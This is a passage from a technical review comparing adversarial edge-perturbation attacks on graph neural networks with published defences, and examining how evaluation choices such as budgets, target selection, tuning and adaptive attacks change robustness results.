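With one changed edge on Cora and no retraining, Nettack made the GCN mislabel 29.6% of targets, all of which the GCN had classified correctly before the attack. GNNGuard mislabelled only 6.8%. The baseline reached 13.2% on the GCN and 6.3% on GNNGuard. GNNGuard cut Nettack's success rate by 77% but the baseline's by only about half, as one might expect if it mainly filters out the kind of edge that Nettack picks. All seven attacks scored between 6.3% and 8.4% on GNNGuard, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points, so the benchmark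 doesn't show which was most effective against it.

The result for GRAND is more informative. The next table gives the percentage of Cora targets that each of three victims mislabelled after an attack changed one edge. The first row is the average over the six published attacks.

| Attack | GCN | GNNGuard | GRAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published attacks, average | 29.0 | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 6.3 | 34.1 |

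GRAND appears about twice as robust as the GCN under the published attacks, but less than half as robust under the baseline. The GCN mislabels 32.1% and GRAND at least 34.1% when each faces the attack that did the most damage to it, so GRAND's apparent protection disappears. The baseline's results on GRAND varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With two changed edges, the baseline fooled GRAND on 63% of targets and the GCN on 23%.

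A failed transfer attack had therefore not revealed a weakness that an attacker could exploit without any model. Ngo and colleagues suggest that links to well-connected nodes bring in a lot of misleading information, and that the defences were designed for other kinds of change. The choice of nodes seems to matter, because the baseline beat purely random changes on GRAND by 13 percentage points on average.

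A defence can also appear perfect because it has stopped using the graph. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages where linked pages mostly belong to different classes, GNNGuard deleted every link. No attack then succeeded on any target at any budget, but GNNGuard was now classifying each page separately.

### Which nodes the attacker has to fool

Many studies copied the way Zügner and colleagues chose Nettack's targets, by margin and at random. Ngo and colleagues criticise this method because few of the nodes it selects have many links. Their 50 targets per run included the 10 correctly classified nodes with the most links and the 10 with the fewest. This selection lowered the attacks' success on undefended victims by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by 15 points on PubMed, but attacks seldom moved more than one place in the average ranking.

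On Cora, three of the strongest attacks fooled undefended victims on 88% of nodes with one link, 61% with five, 31% with ten and 6% with fourteen. Ngo and colleagues conclude that nodes with many links are inherently more robust. However, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks on single targets succeeded equally often regardless of how many links the target had.

The difference comes from the budget. Ngo and colleagues allowed between one and five changes for every target, while Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed changes in proportion to the target's number of links. One change to a node with one link was as effective as five changes to a node with five. In its original tests, Nettack could make two more changes than the target had links, and it also fooled nearly all of the well-connected targets. A node with many links is therefore harder to fool only in that it takes more changes.

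That is still a burden for an attacker who has to persuade someone to accept a friend request for each change. It also limits how far results on citation networks apply to social networks. A paper in Cora-ML has about four links on average, whereas a user in Wang and Gong's Facebook graph has 44, so five changes would transform the paper's neighbourhood but barely alter the user's.

### Tuning the victim changes the ranking

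Researchers often test attacks on victims that use default settings. Ngo and colleagues compared these with tuned victims and found that attack success rates differed by about five percentage points on average, and by up to 21. Tuned victims were generally easier to fool on Cora and Citeseer, but some were harder to fool on PubMed. When Nettack changed five edges on PubMed, its success rate was 18 percentage points lower against tuned GraphSAGE than against the default version.

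Tuning the victims also changed how the attacks ranked. Against GraphSAGE and GIN, another graph neural network, it lowered the baseline's success rate by about nine points and its rank among the seven attacks by nearly three places. Testing only untuned victims would have made the baseline look much more competitive against these models than it is.

The match between surrogate and victim also mattered. PR-BCD, an attack for large graphs that uses a GCN surrogate here, beat Nettack in 10 of 15 comparisons when the victim was a GCN and no model was retrained. Against other undefended models, it did worse than FGA, a much simpler attack that flips the edges with the most promising gradients.

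### Do adaptive attacks matter or not?

PR-BCD is also the only attack that Ngo and colleagues tested in an adaptive version. They report only marginal differences between the adaptive and non-adaptive versions, which seems to contradict Mujkanovic and colleagues.

The name stands for projected randomized block coordinate descent. Like other gradient attacks on graphs, it searches over fractional changes. But a network of 169,343 papers has about 14 billion pairs, far too many to store. PR-BCD works with a random block of pairs, for example a million:

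1. Compute the gradient for the pairs in the block, and adjust their values.
2. Scale the values back so that they stay within the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with high values, and replace the others with new random pairs.
4. Repeat, and finally turn the fractional values into actual changes.

Ngo and colleagues compared two versions of the attack on ElasticGNN, which is designed to tolerate large differences between linked nodes, and on RobustGCN. The transferred version takes its gradient from a GCN, while the adaptive version takes it from the victim. The table gives the percentage of targets that each victim mislabelled on Cora without retraining.

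| Victim and number of changed edges | Transferred from a GCN | Computed on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| ElasticGNN, 1 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| ElasticGNN, 5 | 50.4 | 50.1 |
| RobustGCN, 1 | 32.4 | 27.7 |
| RobustGCN, 2 | 58.0 | 49.3 |
| RobustGCN, 5 | 64.9 | 62.9 |

An attacker with full access to the victim could always use the transferred edges, so the best adaptive attack is at least as strong as the transferred one. On RobustGCN with two edges, the adaptive attack scored nine points lower than the transferred one, so its search must have missed better changes. The attack designed for OpenGraph had the same problem.

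The choice of victims also left little for an adaptive attack to gain. With one changed edge, the transferred PR-BCD fooled RobustGCN on 32.4% of targets and the undefended GCN on 32.1%, so there was no failed transfer that might have hidden a weakness. GNNGuard would have been the interesting case because the transferred attacks did fail against it, but Ngo and colleagues did not run the adaptive version on it. They exclude attacks designed to get around a particular defence's mechanism, arguing that in practice neither side knows what the other is using.

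Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PR-BCD on OGBN-Arxiv, the network with 14 billion pairs, against a GCN that filters out links between dissimilar papers. The filter gave some protection against the transferred attack, but under the adaptive attack the filtered GCN did slightly worse than an ordinary one. They ran this test only once, but it suggests that the two studies disagree mainly because they applied adaptive attacks to different kinds of defence.

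The benchmark is good evidence about an attacker who has the graph and the labels, runs a standard attack on a GCN, and doesn't know how the victim defends itself. With one edge, such an attacker fools GNNGuard on about 7% of Cora's targets. This doesn't show that GNNGuard would withstand an attacker who guessed that it compares features. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' study, the strongest attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features and relied more on deleting links. An attacker using a GCN surrogate has no reason to prefer such changes.

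### A new defence tested both ways

Xue, Li and colleagues (2026, *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*) tested their own defence, ProGAP, against both kinds of attack. ProGAP trains a detector to recognise added links, using a graph where the defender knows which links those are. To protect another graph, the defender keeps the detector fixed and learns small adjustments to the features of vulnerable nodes, such as those with few links. ProGAP then deletes every link with a low score.

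The table gives the victims' percentage accuracy after retraining on the altered graph. The transferred attack is Metattack with 25% of the edges changed.

| Network and attack | GCN | SVD-GCN | GNNGuard | ProGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, transferred | 57.5 | 61.5 | 57.6 | 70.9 |
| Citeseer, adaptive | 45.6 | 45.9 | 48.8 | 67.7 |
| Cora-ML, transferred | 60.0 | 74.7 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| Cora-ML, adaptive | 64.8 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
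| PubMed, transferred | 70.5 | 82.6 | 70.6 | 83.6 |
| PubMed, adaptive | 82.5 | 79.5 | – | 84.6 |

SVD-GCN again looks much better under the transferred attack than under a direct one. Its lead over the undefended GCN on Cora-ML is 15 percentage points under the transferred attack but only 3 under the direct attack. On PubMed, it leads by 12 points under the transferred attack and trails by 3 under the direct attack. GNNGuard, the best defence in the benchmark's tests on citation networks, barely improves on the GCN under the transferred attack. This suggests that a defence that works against one misleading link to a target may fail when an attacker changes a quarter of the edges before training.

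ProGAP stays ahead under both attacks, which is better evidence than most defences have. But the adaptive attack seems to have been weak. On PubMed, it reduced the undefended GCN's accuracy only from 84.0% to 82.5%, whereas the transferred attack reduced it to 70.5%. A small budget could explain the difference, but Xue and colleagues don't state the adaptive attack's budget, so the two rows for each network aren't directly comparable.

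The SVD-GCN result on Cora-ML is another reason for doubt. Xue and colleagues' adaptive attack left SVD-GCN 67% accurate. Mujkanovic and colleagues had earlier spent three days working out how to get past its low-rank approximation, and their attack brought accuracy below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. Unless Xue and colleagues' attack was allowed to change even fewer edges, it missed a severe weakness in SVD-GCN, and it could have missed one in ProGAP too.
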